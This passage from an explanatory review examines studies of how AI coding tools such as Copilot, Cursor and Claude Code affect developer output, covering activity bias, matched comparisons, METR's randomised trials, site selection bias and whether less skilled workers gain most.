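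The early timing is also suspicious, because commits to Python packages were already up by about 5.6 a quarter, or 32%, before Copilot's general release in June 2022. Maintainers of popular packages may have had the test version, but if testers wrote a third of all commits, they would have had to double their output to produce that rise. By comparison, developers who took up Copilot in the company trials completed about 26% more pull requests.

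Yeverechyahu and colleagues call their estimates of 28 to 40% a lower bound, since many contributors did not use Copilot. *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development*, which uses GitHub's own records of Copilot use, reports a 5.9% gain in a project's code contributions. The two studies cover different projects and may count contributions differently, but a gap this wide suggests that part of the 28 to 40% came from other things that favoured Python.

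### Cursor makes its agent the default

Cursor released a coding agent in November 2024. A developer describes a change in plain language, and the agent searches the project, edits the files and runs commands. According to Sacra's *Cursor Shifts to Agentic IDE*, Cursor announced in February 2025 that the agent was now the default mode, though customers could still use the older modes.

In a 2025 study of data from 1,000 organisations, Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, used Cursor's decision to make its agent the default. According to *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, an article in the Research-Driven Engineering Leadership newsletter, the main estimate compares 24 organisations that had Cursor with 8 that did not. Weekly merges, the changes a team accepts into its code, rose by 39% after the agent became the default.

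The comparison is small, and neither the newsletter nor LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) gives a margin of error for it. A rough one is easy to work out. Suppose that, apart from the agent, growth in merges typically varies between organisations by 40 percentage points. The standard error would be

40 × √(1/24 + 1/8) ≈ 16 points,

and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 72%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the eight comparison organisations.

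LeadDev also reports that merges at the organisations with the agent rose "by more than a quarter". This could be consistent with the 39% figure if merges at the other eight organisations fell by about a tenth, because 1.25 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.39. Part of the 39% would then depend on why those eight merged less code.

Cursor chose the date the default changed, but organisations chose whether to be customers. Firms that buy a new coding tool early may also be hiring faster or trying other AI tools, in which case their merges would have grown faster than other firms' anyway. The models inside the editor were also improving, and if a stronger one arrived around the time the default changed, the estimate would include its effect. Melas-Kyriazi's *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* describes a later study by Cursor and Sarkar of 500 client companies, which found that better models lead developers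 to use AI more. Customers could already use the agent in the three months before it became the default, so the starting point may include some of the gain, which would make the estimate too low.

The share of merged changes that teams later undid did not change significantly over the following six months, and LeadDev reports that the share of bug fixes fell. This is some reassurance about quality, but a moderate rise in undone changes could easily go unnoticed in a sample of 32 organisations, and teams rarely undo code just because it is hard to maintain. Cursor's president, Oskar Schulz, called the findings encouraging but said that no single measure yet captures what AI does for software engineering.

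### Who accepted the agent's code

Developers with 6.6 more years of work experience (one standard deviation) accepted the agent's code at a 6% higher rate, even after Sarkar controlled for role, sector and seniority. With autocomplete, less experienced workers accepted more. Experienced developers were also more likely to ask the agent for a plan before any code, and people who planned first accepted more of its code. One explanation is that an agent needs clear instructions, which someone who knows the project can give more easily.

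Sarkar measured how often people accepted the agent's code, not how much they benefited from it, so this result may not contradict the pattern among support agents and in the Copilot trials, where newer staff gained most. Experienced developers may give the agent tasks that suit it, or spot sooner which requests will fail. Designers accepted the agent's code 14% more often than engineers did, but they may have asked for simpler things or been less able to see what was wrong with the code.

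### Whom the estimates describe

Under all three rules, a company set the access date, so developers could not get access earlier to suit a big project. But each result covers only the people the rule sorted. The average top maintainer ranked about 364 places inside GitHub's cut-off, well beyond the 100 places the comparison covers. The language estimates are for volunteers who pick their own tasks, and employees with assigned work may have less room to do more. Cursor's 24 organisations had already decided that the product was worth having. A firm that buys it later because its competitors have it may gain less than 39%, even if Sarkar's estimate is right.

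## Coding tools adopted at the developer's own time

Cursor's customers could not choose the day the agent became the default, but developers can usually install a coding tool whenever they like, and many do so just before a busy period. Suppose a developer makes 5 commits in a normal week and 15 in each of the first three weeks of a new project, and installs a coding agent on the day the project starts. Even if the agent has no effect, the developer makes 12.5 commits a week over the first four weeks with it, 150% more than before. Attributing this increase to the agent is an error called activity bias. A flat trend before adoption doesn't rule it out, because the project and the tool start on the same day.

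If a company sets targets for pull requests, developers can split one change into two, which doubles the count without any extra work.

### Matching adopters with developers from the year before

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang tried to reduce activity bias and measure what remained. They studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers between 2022 and early 2026, using public activity and Microsoft's records of who used Copilot. They distinguished between autocomplete, interactive agents that edit and run code while the developer watches, and autonomous agents that work unattended and deliver a pull request.

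For each adopter, the study considered developers who had never adopted any of the tools and had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. It chose the one whose commits over the preceding 11 weeks were closest to the adopter's. Where only subscription dates were available, it matched by week and required both developers to be active in the matched week. It then compared how the two developers' commits changed, each as a percentage of that developer's own earlier average. Both developers were working at the matched times, so a short burst of activity should affect both.

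The controls come from 2024 because developers who seem to be avoiding AI in 2025 may be using it in ways that leave no public trace, and those who do avoid it may be losing interest in coding. But if activity grew faster in 2025 than in 2024 for reasons other than adopting the tool, such as better general chatbots, the estimate includes that growth.

Between 21 and 30 weeks after adoption, autocomplete raised commits by 36%, interactive agents raised the commits that developers made themselves by 109%, and autonomous agents added commits equal to 34% of a developer's earlier total. Demirer, Musolff and Yang report the rounded cumulative gains as 40%, 140% and 180%.

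The sum combines gains from different groups of developers. The 36% is for developers who subscribed to Copilot in 2022, and the other two figures are for developers who took up agents in 2025, many of whom probably already had autocomplete. The gains are also averages of percentages, so a developer who goes from one commit a week to three raises the average far more than one who goes from 40 to 45. With interactive agents, the most active tenth of developers made 12% more commits, while those in the third-lowest tenth made 196% more. The most active developers write a large share of all code, so total output probably rose by much less than 109%.

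To see how much activity bias remained, the researchers applied the same method to two tools without AI, GitHub Pro (a paid account) and Docker (a program that packages software with everything it needs to run). In the first week after adoption, commits rose by 137% with GitHub Pro and 413% with Docker. These increases mostly faded within about five weeks, leaving long-run effects of 14% for GitHub Pro, which is not significant, and 23% for Docker. The researchers treat Docker's 23% as an upper limit on the bias, which would leave 86 of the 109 percentage points for interactive agents.

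Docker's figure is a sensible benchmark but not a true limit. People who installed an AI agent in its first months may have been starting bigger projects than people who installed Docker. But some people who adopted Docker in 2025 probably also used AI, which would make the benchmark too high.

The company trials of Copilot provide another check because they assigned the tool at random. They found a 26% increase in pull requests. Demirer, Musolff and Yang regard this as consistent with their own estimate of 36% for autocomplete, but that estimate is for commits. For pull requests, the matched comparison gives only 11%. This is within the 6 to 46% range that the trials allow, but the range is so wide that the agreement is weak evidence.

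### Much more code, few more releases

The gains shrink at each step between writing code and publishing software. The table shows the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, with Docker for comparison. A release is a packaged version of a project that its developers publish for users.

| | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +183% |
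| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +68% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +23% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +66% | +72% | +22% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +4% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | +12% |

Adding the first two figures in the bottom row gives the study's headline rise of about 30% in releases, compared with 180% in commits. The researchers attribute the gap to bottlenecks, because AI writes code quickly but people still have to review it, combine it with other code and decide what to publish.

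They describe this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. If the previous stage's output grows by a factor A and human effort stays the same, then

growth of this stage = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here θ measures how heavily the stage depends on what it receives from the stage before. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. Suppose developers write twice as much code and reviewers work the same hours, with θ at 0.75. If σ is 1, reviewed code rises by 68%. If σ is 0, every piece of code needs a fixed amount of review, and reviewed code doesn't rise at all. The researchers' estimate for σ is 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3 and gives

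(0.75 × 1/8 + 0.25)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.43,

a rise of 43%. Under that estimate, even an unlimited supply of code would raise reviewed code by only 59%.

The researchers chose θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25 because these values best reproduce the figures for autocomplete, which helps only with the first stage. The predictions below come from starting with the rise in lines of code and applying the formula five times. The Docker predictions use the same two values.

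| | Autocomplete, model | Autocomplete, actual | Docker, model | Docker, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files changed | +54% | +51% | +52% | +68% |
| Commits | +30% | +36% | +29% | +23% |
| Pull requests | +19% | +11% | +19% | +22% |
| Projects worked on | +13% | +14% | +13% | +4% |
| Releases | +9% | +10% | +9% | +12% |

The model also fits Docker fairly well, although Docker doesn't write code, so part of the decline from lines to releases may come from the measures themselves. One large file can multiply a developer's weekly line count, whereas most developers publish few releases whatever tools they use. The estimate of 0.25 is therefore weak evidence about AI in particular, and the researchers call the model highly stylised. For interactive agents, it predicts far smaller gains in commits and pull requests than they found, which they take as a sign that agents also help with later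 stages.

The 30% rise in releases may also overstate the effect of AI tools. Releases rose by 12% among people who took up Docker, slightly more than among people who took up autocomplete. If activity bias explains a similar amount of the gain from AI tools, their true effect on releases is well below 30%.

Apple's app store added between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000, and new apps on Google Play recovered after years of decline. But the total use that each month's new apps attracted in their first three months did not rise in any of these stores. On Apple's store, the share of new apps that got fewer than ten ratings in that time rose from 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be of poor quality, or people may have no more time for new apps than before.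 AI tools were available to developers for every store, so the comparison has no control group and can't show how many apps or users there would have been without the tools.

### A company that ordered twice the output

In June 2025, the software company that He and colleagues studied set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. It paid for unlimited use of Cursor and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target in the tenth month.

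Output changed little on the date of the announcement. It jumped by about 12% when each developer started using AI, and it was higher among developers who had used AI more. Together, the jump and the additional gain from use imply that the average user was producing 1.46 times as much by April 2026. The rest of the doubling came in early 2026, among users and non-users alike. He and colleagues conclude that AI raised the company's output by a factor of between 1.5 and 2.09, depending on how much of that shared rise was due to AI, for example through automated code review.

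The lower figure is less secure than it looks. Developers who write more pull requests also accumulate more AI-written code, so part of the link between use and output is automatic. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, but heavy use may also reflect a heavy workload, which is activity bias in another form. If the researchers treat the effect as a single step instead, the answer depends on the method:

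| Method | Effect of adopting AI on pull requests |
|---|---|
| Regression without month constants | +42% |
| Two-way regression | +22% |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna | +18%, not significant |
| Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess | +14%, significant only at the 10% level |

Few developers were still without AI by early 2026, so the last two methods have only a small comparison group. The control group also included AI users, which makes the estimates too low. Of the 113 developers with no recorded use, 36 had written at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-made.

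He and colleagues checked whether developers had gamed the target. Splitting work would have made pull requests smaller, but the median grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Bug fixes and new features grew faster than routine upkeep. Developers worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. These checks make it unlikely that the count rose only because developers gamed the target. But AI tends to write longer code, so larger pull requests don't prove that developers achieved more.

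The target did not include the work of reviewing pull requests. The number of pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. By the end, automated reviewers covered 84% of pull requests.

The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed flat. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, although less careful reviewers may find fewer faults. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.7.

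### Microsoft's command-line agents

Microsoft had no such target when it offered its engineers Claude Code and Copilot CLI in early 2026. Both are command-line agents, which developers instruct by typing into a text window. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied engineers who used either tool in the week of 5 January. They predicted how many pull requests these engineers would have merged without the agents, using 461 days of earlier data and the output of colleagues who never used them. Between 5 January and 29 April, the adopters merged 24% more pull requests than predicted, with a range of 14.5 to 33.7%. Copilot had been in their code editors for years, so the increase is the gain from adding agents to older AI tools.

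The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could be due to chance. A gain that lasts four months is unlikely to come from a short burst of work, since the jumps with GitHub Pro and Docker faded in about five weeks. But activity bias can last longer if early adopters were the people starting a large project that year. Murphy-Hill and colleagues tested the method with an invented launch on 6 October 2025 and found no effect (−1.1%). This shows that the method doesn't produce a false gain on an ordinary date, but not whether the same engineers would have had an unusually productive spring without the tools.

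They also compared each engineer's weeks with one another. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks with three days of agent use than in their own weeks without any, and 50% more in weeks with five or more days. Activity bias is a serious problem for this comparison, because an engineer who takes three days off can't use an agent on five days and will probably also merge less. The researchers treat the result as an association.

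The same comparison gave a gain of 25% for Copilot CLI and 11% for Claude Code. Microsoft had opened Claude Code only to certain divisions and individuals, so users of the two tools may have been doing different work. The researchers acknowledge that they work for Microsoft, which owns the maker of Copilot CLI.

### Speed and quality in open-source projects

A similar study, *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, compared 806 open-source GitHub projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 comparable projects that did not. It dated adoption by the first appearance of a Cursor settings file. In the first month, adopting projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they would have otherwise, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from software that scans code for likely faults rose by 30% and code complexity rose by 41%, and both stayed higher.

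The researchers argue that the extra warnings and complexity later slowed the projects down, and a further statistical model supports this. Activity bias is a simpler explanation for at least part of the pattern. Developers naturally add a settings file when they begin a burst of work, and the output of people who added a Docker file rose and fell in much the same way. Activity bias has more trouble explaining the lasting rise in complexity. Larger projects are usually more complex, but complexity still rose after the researchers accounted for the pace of development.

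According to He and colleagues' survey of the research, developers rewrite autonomous agents' code more often than other code, and although agents' pull requests merge faster, reviewers accept a smaller share of them. Those figures compare agents' work with people's, and the two may involve different tasks.

### A randomised trial that found a slowdown

An experimenter can avoid activity bias by randomly deciding when developers may use AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) did this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a study for METR, which evaluates AI systems. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects were mature and averaged over a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated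 coin toss then decided whether AI was allowed on each task.

Developers defined their tasks before each one was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, so they could not raise their results by splitting work or by choosing busier weeks to use AI. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool, and mostly chose Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers paid them $150 an hour.

The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. They took 19% longer when allowed to use AI, with a range of 2 to 39%. The raw difference was 34%, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, and the 19% adjusts for that. Beforehand, the developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved 20%.

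Screen recordings show where the time went. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking what it produced. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five:

- Developers were too optimistic about AI and used it where it didn't help.
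- They already knew their projects very well.
- The projects were large and complex.
- The AI's output was unreliable.
- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked.

They warn that they had too little data to test these explanations separately. The trial also relied on developers' own reports of their working time, though different ways of measuring the outcome gave similar results. Even with only 16 developers, the trial is precise enough to make a large speed-up for this group very unlikely, but it provides little evidence about developers in other settings.

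### Why the trial became hard to repeat

The organisation started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The rules were similar, but the pay was $50 an hour. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result is statistically significant, and the organisation calls its data an unreliable signal.

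The main difficulty was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, which are probably the tasks where AI helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three. The average saving is 27.5%, but if the developer submits only the first seven, the measured saving is 5%. One participant finished none of the tasks that the coin toss had assigned to be done without AI.

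Agents also made time harder to measure, because developers often did something else while an agent worked. METR believes developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than in early 2025, but considers its data only very weak evidence of how much more. It is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials with fixed tasks that participants can't choose. Randomly assigning developers, instead of tasks, to work with or without AI would stop developers from withholding tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join.

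### Tools, projects and outcomes

The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Tools | Developers | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | Mostly Cursor, early 2025 | 16 experts in their own mature projects | Time per task | 19% longer |
| *Speed at the Cost of Quality* | Cursor, 2024 to 2025 | 806 open-source projects | Lines added | 3 to 5 times as many, gone after two months |
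| He and colleagues | Cursor and Claude Code, to April 2026 | One company | Pull requests | +12% at first, later +46% |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Command-line agents, early 2026 | Microsoft engineers | Merged pull requests | +24% |
| *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* | Interactive agents, 2025 to 2026 | GitHub users | Commits | +109% |

Better tools probably explain part of the conflict. The developers who returned for the second trial went from an estimated slowdown to an estimated speedup, though the second estimate is noisy. Among the earliest users of Claude Code on GitHub, the gain in commits rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. He and colleagues found no extra gain for AI users after any model release, but their test was weak because only 36 developers at the company were still working without AI by the last release. Better tools can't explain why projects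 that adopted Cursor produced so much more code in the same period that expert developers using Cursor were slower.

The choice of outcome can explain why the studies disagree. In the randomised trial, developers with AI wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of expected task time, but their tasks took 19% longer. A study that counted lines would have reported a large gain from the same tasks. This is the most direct evidence that both studies can be right, and it makes lines of code a poor measure of productivity.

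The age of the code also seems to matter. At the company with the doubling target, adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The projects in the trial were ten years old on average, and developers slowed down more on tasks they knew well. Seniority alone is a less likely explanation, since gains at the company did not differ significantly between junior and senior engineers, and Microsoft engineers with 5 to 15 years at the firm merged about 21% more in weeks with three days of agent use.

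Activity bias could also widen the gap, since it raises the estimates in every study except the trial. Docker's 23% is the best available guide to the size of this bias on GitHub. A bias that large would account for nearly all of the 24% gain at Microsoft, but the bias there may be smaller because engineers at a large company have steadier work than people with projects on GitHub.

Developers can finish more work even if each task takes longer. Suppose a change takes an hour by hand, or 80 minutes with an agent, of which the developer spends 30 minutes giving instructions and checking the result. The developer then has 50 minutes for other work, and may merge an extra pull request that day. One senior engineer at Microsoft described working like this, with each exchange taking 10 to 15 minutes and meetings or reviews filling the gaps. This way of working was probably rarer in the early-2025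 trial, where developers spent only about 4% of their time waiting for the AI.

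## How far the results carry to other firms, tools and years

The studies of coding tools covered different developers, tools and outcomes, which is one reason their results differ. Such differences also make it hard to apply a rollout's result elsewhere. The table lists the main studies, ordered roughly by how users got the tool, from random assignment to their own choice.

| Setting | Who got access | Tool and date | Length of comparison | Outcome | Estimate |
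|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online retailer, questions before a purchase | Random consumers | Chatbot, 2023 | 2 months | Sales | +16.3% against no help |
| Online retailer, search | Random consumers | Query translation, 2024 | 9 days | Sales | +2.9% |
| Alibaba support | Random agents | Suggested solutions, 2024 | 4 weeks | Length of chat | −1.1% |
| Three companies | Random developers or teams | Copilot autocomplete, 2022–23 | 2 to 8 months | Pull requests | +26.1% (effect of use) |
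| 66 large firms | Workers chosen by lottery | Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2023–24 | 6 months | Weekly hours on email | −1.3 of 11.7 |
| Mature open-source projects | Random tasks | Mostly Cursor, early 2025 | One task, about 2 hours | Time per task | +19% |
| Google searches | Removed for random users | AI Overviews, 2026 | 2 weeks | Clicks on searches with a summary | −38% |
| Software company's support | Managers and training slots | Reply assistant, 2020–21 | Several months | Issues resolved per hour | +15% |
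| Change.org | Three countries first | Writing tool, 2023 | 11 weeks | Petitions with 10 signatures | −5.3 points |
| Python packages | Supported languages | Copilot, 2021–22 | 15 months | Commits | +20% to +40% |
| Freelancer.com | Paid plans | AI Bid Writer, 2023 | 5 months | Callbacks | +0.38 points |
| Microsoft engineers | Own choice | Command-line agents, 2026 | 4 months | Merged pull requests | +24% |
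| GitHub users | Own choice | Interactive agents, 2025 | 30 weeks | Commits | +109% |

The outcomes in the last column are too different to average meaningfully. None of the randomized comparisons lasted longer than about eight months, and the rules for who got access, and when, tend to be weakest for the newest work tools. Companies assigned autocomplete and chat assistants by lottery between 2022 and 2024, but both studies of coding agents in the table rely on developers who chose when to start using them.

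### Which firms and tasks researchers get to study

A result from one firm applies exactly to another only if the tool would have the same effect in both, which is rarely plausible. With results from many firms, it is enough that the firms studied are typical on average. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, states the condition for people with the same observed characteristics:

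average of τₛ over the sites studied = average of τₛ over the other sites,

where τₛ is the effect at site s. Site selection bias arises when the condition fails because the sites that get studied respond unusually well or badly.

Allcott could test the condition because the American company Opower had run nearly the same experiment 111 times, on 8.6 million households. Opower mails people letters that compare their electricity use with their neighbours' and suggest ways to save. The letters cut electricity use by an average of 1.7% at the first ten sites and 1.26% at the 101 later ones.

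Allcott tried to predict the later results from detailed data on 508,000 households at the first ten sites, adjusting for differences such as electric heating. The two methods overpredicted by 0.41 and 0.66 percentage points, an error of a third to a half. Adjusting for electric heating made the prediction worse. Homes with electric heating had saved more at the early sites and were more common at the later ones, so the method predicted a larger effect there. The predictions for individual sites did not correlate with the actual results.

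Electricity suppliers often began with their heaviest users, who respond most to the letters. Suppliers in richer, more environmentally minded areas were more likely to join, and their customers also responded more. Many for-profit suppliers, whose customers responded less, waited for early results. These choices were sensible, and each trial measured its own effect correctly.

Several of the AI studies covered settings where large gains seemed likely. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, report that the online retailer was using generative AI in more than 40 applications by 2024, so the seven workflows that its managers picked for the trials are a small and promising part of its AI use. In the study by He and colleagues, the company had unlimited tool budgets, many new projects and a public target, so they call their estimates an upper bound for the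 industry. According to Conversable Economist's *Some evidence on AI productivity and labor markets* (2026), researchers have also tended to study jobs in which large gains seemed likely.

Companies also control what outsiders can see. Two of the five researchers in the retail study consulted for the retailer during the project, and a third worked there. The retailer withheld chat transcripts, and the researchers could not publish their tables on what consumers bought elsewhere on the site because the data were commercially sensitive. According to MIT Sloan, the companies in the Copilot trials designed and ran the experiments themselves. None of this shows that a firm suppressed a bad result. Fang and colleagues published the disappointing advertising trial, and Cui and colleagues reported the one that Accenture abandoned. But a company can decline to share a disappointing trial, and outsiders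 don't know how many have done so.

If the AI studies were as unrepresentative as Opower's first ten sites, a 15% gain would shrink to about 11% elsewhere, though there is no particular reason to expect the same proportion. Selection can also make early results understate the gains elsewhere. Allcott notes that innovative organisations may already have many effective programs, which leaves a new one less to add. AI tools also improve quickly, whereas Opower's letter changed little, so late adopters may gain more than early ones even if the tool suits them less.

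Nobody seems to have run a test like Allcott's on an AI tool. The Microsoft 365 Copilot trial comes closest, because Dillon and colleagues ran a separate lottery at each of 66 firms. Researchers could check whether the firms that joined in 2023 gained more than those that joined in late 2024. But there were only about 108 workers per firm, so the estimates for single firms would be noisy, and the product may have changed between those dates. All 66 firms had agreed to take part, so researchers would learn nothing about firms that refused.

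### What an old estimate is worth

The support assistant at the software company dates from 2020 and 2021, and the retailer's tools from 2023 and 2024. Tools have improved since then, but the old estimates can be treated as minimums only if the comparison is still with people who have no AI. Suppose a support agent resolves 2.0 issues an hour unaided, 2.3 with the old assistant and 2.6 with a new one. Compared with no AI, the old assistant's effect is 15% and the new one's is 30%, but the new one adds only 13% for a company that already has the old one. A company that bought its first assistant years ago may therefore gain less from an upgrade than it did from that first assistant, even if the new product is much better.

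The work also changes over time. If a chatbot now answers the questions about passwords, human agents are left with the harder ones, and an estimate from when they handled both no longer applies to their job. An old study is more useful as evidence of how a tool helps than of how much it helps. An assistant trained on the best agents' chats can probably still bring newcomers up to speed, but estimating the size of the gain requires newer data.

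Researchers can update an old estimate by measuring how results change with the model. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, a 2026 review by Fruits and Stout for the International Center for Law & Economics, describes a randomised trial by Merali (2024) with 300 professional translators. It reports that for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, translators took 12.3% less time and the quality of their work rose by 0.18 standard deviations. A forecaster could extrapolate this trend to newer models, but the trend may change, and translation is unusual because the model's output becomes the product so directly.

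When an old study and a new one come from different places, it is hard to separate the effect of newer tools from the other differences between the studies. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* avoids some of this problem by applying one method to three generations of coding tools on GitHub. But the developers who took up autocomplete in 2022 had been making about 18 commits a week, while those who took up interactive agents in 2025 had been making about 6. Less active developers gain more in percentage terms, so part of the rise in gains from 36% to 109% could be due to differences in who adopted the tools.

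Differences in how active developers were beforehand seem to explain only a small part of the gap between autocomplete and interactive agents. Among the most active quarter of each group, commits rose by 21% with autocomplete, from an average of 24 a week, and by 62% with interactive agents, from an average of 21. The gain with agents was about three times as large, much as in the full groups.

In the same study, the gain among Claude Code's first users rose after Anthropic released a better model. The first Copilot users had the same model throughout the period, and their gain did not rise later. This is fairly good evidence that the effect of agents grew more because models improved than because developers gained practice, although other things also changed in late 2025 and the comparison covers two different groups of developers.

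A company could get cleaner evidence by keeping a small random group of staff on the previous version at every upgrade. The workplace, tasks and outcome measure would stay the same, so each comparison would measure what the new version added. The problems with METR's second trial show how hard it is to keep conditions the same. The online retailer would be a good place for such tests. Its AI systems handled about 50 million requests a day in mid-2024 and more than a billion a day one year later, so the published trials describe its first attempts. This growth suggests the retailer thinks the tools are worthwhile, but it does not measure their effect.

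### Short trials and distant outcomes

People try out a new tool and then settle into a routine or give it up. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* shows how much the measured effect can depend on when a study stops. The table gives the rise in commits relative to each developer's earlier average.

| Weeks after adoption | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | +61% | +115% | +85% |
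| 11–20 | +40% | +90% | +44% |
| 21–30 | +36% | +109% | +34% |

A study of autonomous agents that stopped after ten weeks would have reported an effect two and a half times as large as the later one. Activity bias inflates the early weeks, so some of the decline does not reflect a loss of interest in the tool. In other studies, the extra code in projects that adopted Cursor was gone after two months, and by the second year the shift in maintainers' work had shrunk to about a quarter of its peak.

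Short trials can also miss gains. Alibaba's agents were still increasing their use of the suggestions when the trial ended in its fourth week. At the software company, the effect levelled off after two months and then held, perhaps because the assistant was built into the program that agents had to use all day.

The evidence on shoppers covers the shortest periods. The retailer's trial of push messages ran for about a month, but Fang and colleagues analysed only the first day because the dataset was so large. They also had no data on whether customers stayed with the retailer.

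Effects also tend to shrink as the outcome gets further from the task the tool helps with. Alibaba's assistant sped up diagnosis far more than whole chats, AI drafts led employers to post more jobs but not to hire more people, and coding tools raised commits far more than releases. A company estimating a tool's value should therefore look for a study that measures something close to its own income or costs, even if that study is smaller.

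The usual outcomes are imperfect measures of value. A resolved issue may be one that a clearer bill would have prevented, and a pull request may add a feature that nobody uses. Fewer clicks on search results are a loss to publishers, but the searchers in the browser experiment were just as satisfied. Later counts of faults are also incomplete, since the share of undone changes misses maintenance problems and many defects, as He and colleagues note. A gain in one measure at one workplace is therefore a poor guide to a different measure at another.

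### Do less skilled users gain most?

Reviews of this research often report that AI helps weaker or newer workers most. Fruits and Stout find this pattern, which they call "skill compression," across many settings. Support for it from the staged rollouts is mixed.

| Setting | Measure of skill | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Software company's support | Earlier performance | +36% for the lowest fifth, about zero for the top fifth |
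| Alibaba support | Earlier ratings | Ratings up 0.81 for the lowest fifth, down 0.28 for the top fifth |
| European financial firm | Time in the job | Calls 17% shorter for newer agents, 7% for the rest |
| Online retailer | Customers' past spending | Larger percentage gains for low spenders |
| Microsoft developers, autocomplete | Time in the job and seniority | Larger for newer staff, difference not significant |
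| GitHub users, interactive agents | Earlier activity | +217% for the least active quarter, +62% for the most active |
| Company with the doubling target | Seniority | No significant difference |
| Cursor's customers | Work experience | Experienced developers accepted more of the agent's code |

The pattern is clearest in customer support, where everyone does much the same task and the assistant supplies what newcomers lack. Ranking people by recent results exaggerates the pattern, but it also appeared at the financial firm, where the researchers sorted agents by time in the job.

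The tendency for less experienced workers to gain more from AI is weaker in software, and one large study found the reverse. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) trained a program to spot AI-written Python functions in more than 30 million commits by 160,097 developers. It estimates that AI raised their quarterly output by 3.6%, and that the benefit went to experienced developers. Unlike in a staged rollout, developers decided for themselves when to use AI, so the experienced ones may have picked better moments. But the result fits the pattern among Cursor's customers, where experience may have helped people direct the agent.

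The result can also depend on whether gains are measured in percentages or in units. The least active quarter of GitHub users made 0.4 commits a week before they adopted an interactive agent, so their 217% rise was about 0.9 extra commits a week. The most active tenth rose by only 12%, but they had been making at least 21 commits a week, so they added 2.5 or more. Managers would draw different conclusions depending on whether they care about inequality or total output.

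Some experiments outside the rollouts show what else affects who gains from AI. Fruits and Stout describe one by Caplin and colleagues in which people judged ages with help from AI. People of low ability who knew it gained the most. Overconfident people gained less, presumably because they overruled good advice. Among Merali's translators, the less skilled gained about four times as much as the others. However, Cruces and colleagues cite *When GenAI Increases Inequality* (Roldan, 2024), a study of a university debating competition.

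Smaller gaps in output don't necessarily mean smaller gaps in skill. In the experiment by Cruces and colleagues, AI narrowed the gap between people with more and less education, but the gap was still there when they did another exercise without AI. If a firm hires less experienced people because the tool makes up for their inexperience, the firm becomes dependent on the tool.

### How well the evidence agrees

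These studies are still strong evidence because the people in them were doing their own jobs, with pay, customers or reputations at stake, and many samples run to thousands. Studies with different designs often agree on the direction of the effect when they cover similar work. For example, support agents got faster whether a lottery, a training schedule or a whole-team rollout decided who got access first. Agreement on size is harder to judge, because some estimates, such as those from the Copilot lotteries, have wide margins of error.

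Randomised trials can still be useful when their sites are unusual. In Allcott's data, a randomised result from other sites predicted a site's true effect better than a non-randomised estimate made at the site itself. For a firm without its own trial, the best guide may therefore be a lottery run elsewhere, adjusted downward for site selection, rather than a before-and-after comparison of its own staff.

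Reviews of the wider literature put the typical gain somewhat above zero and below the headlines:

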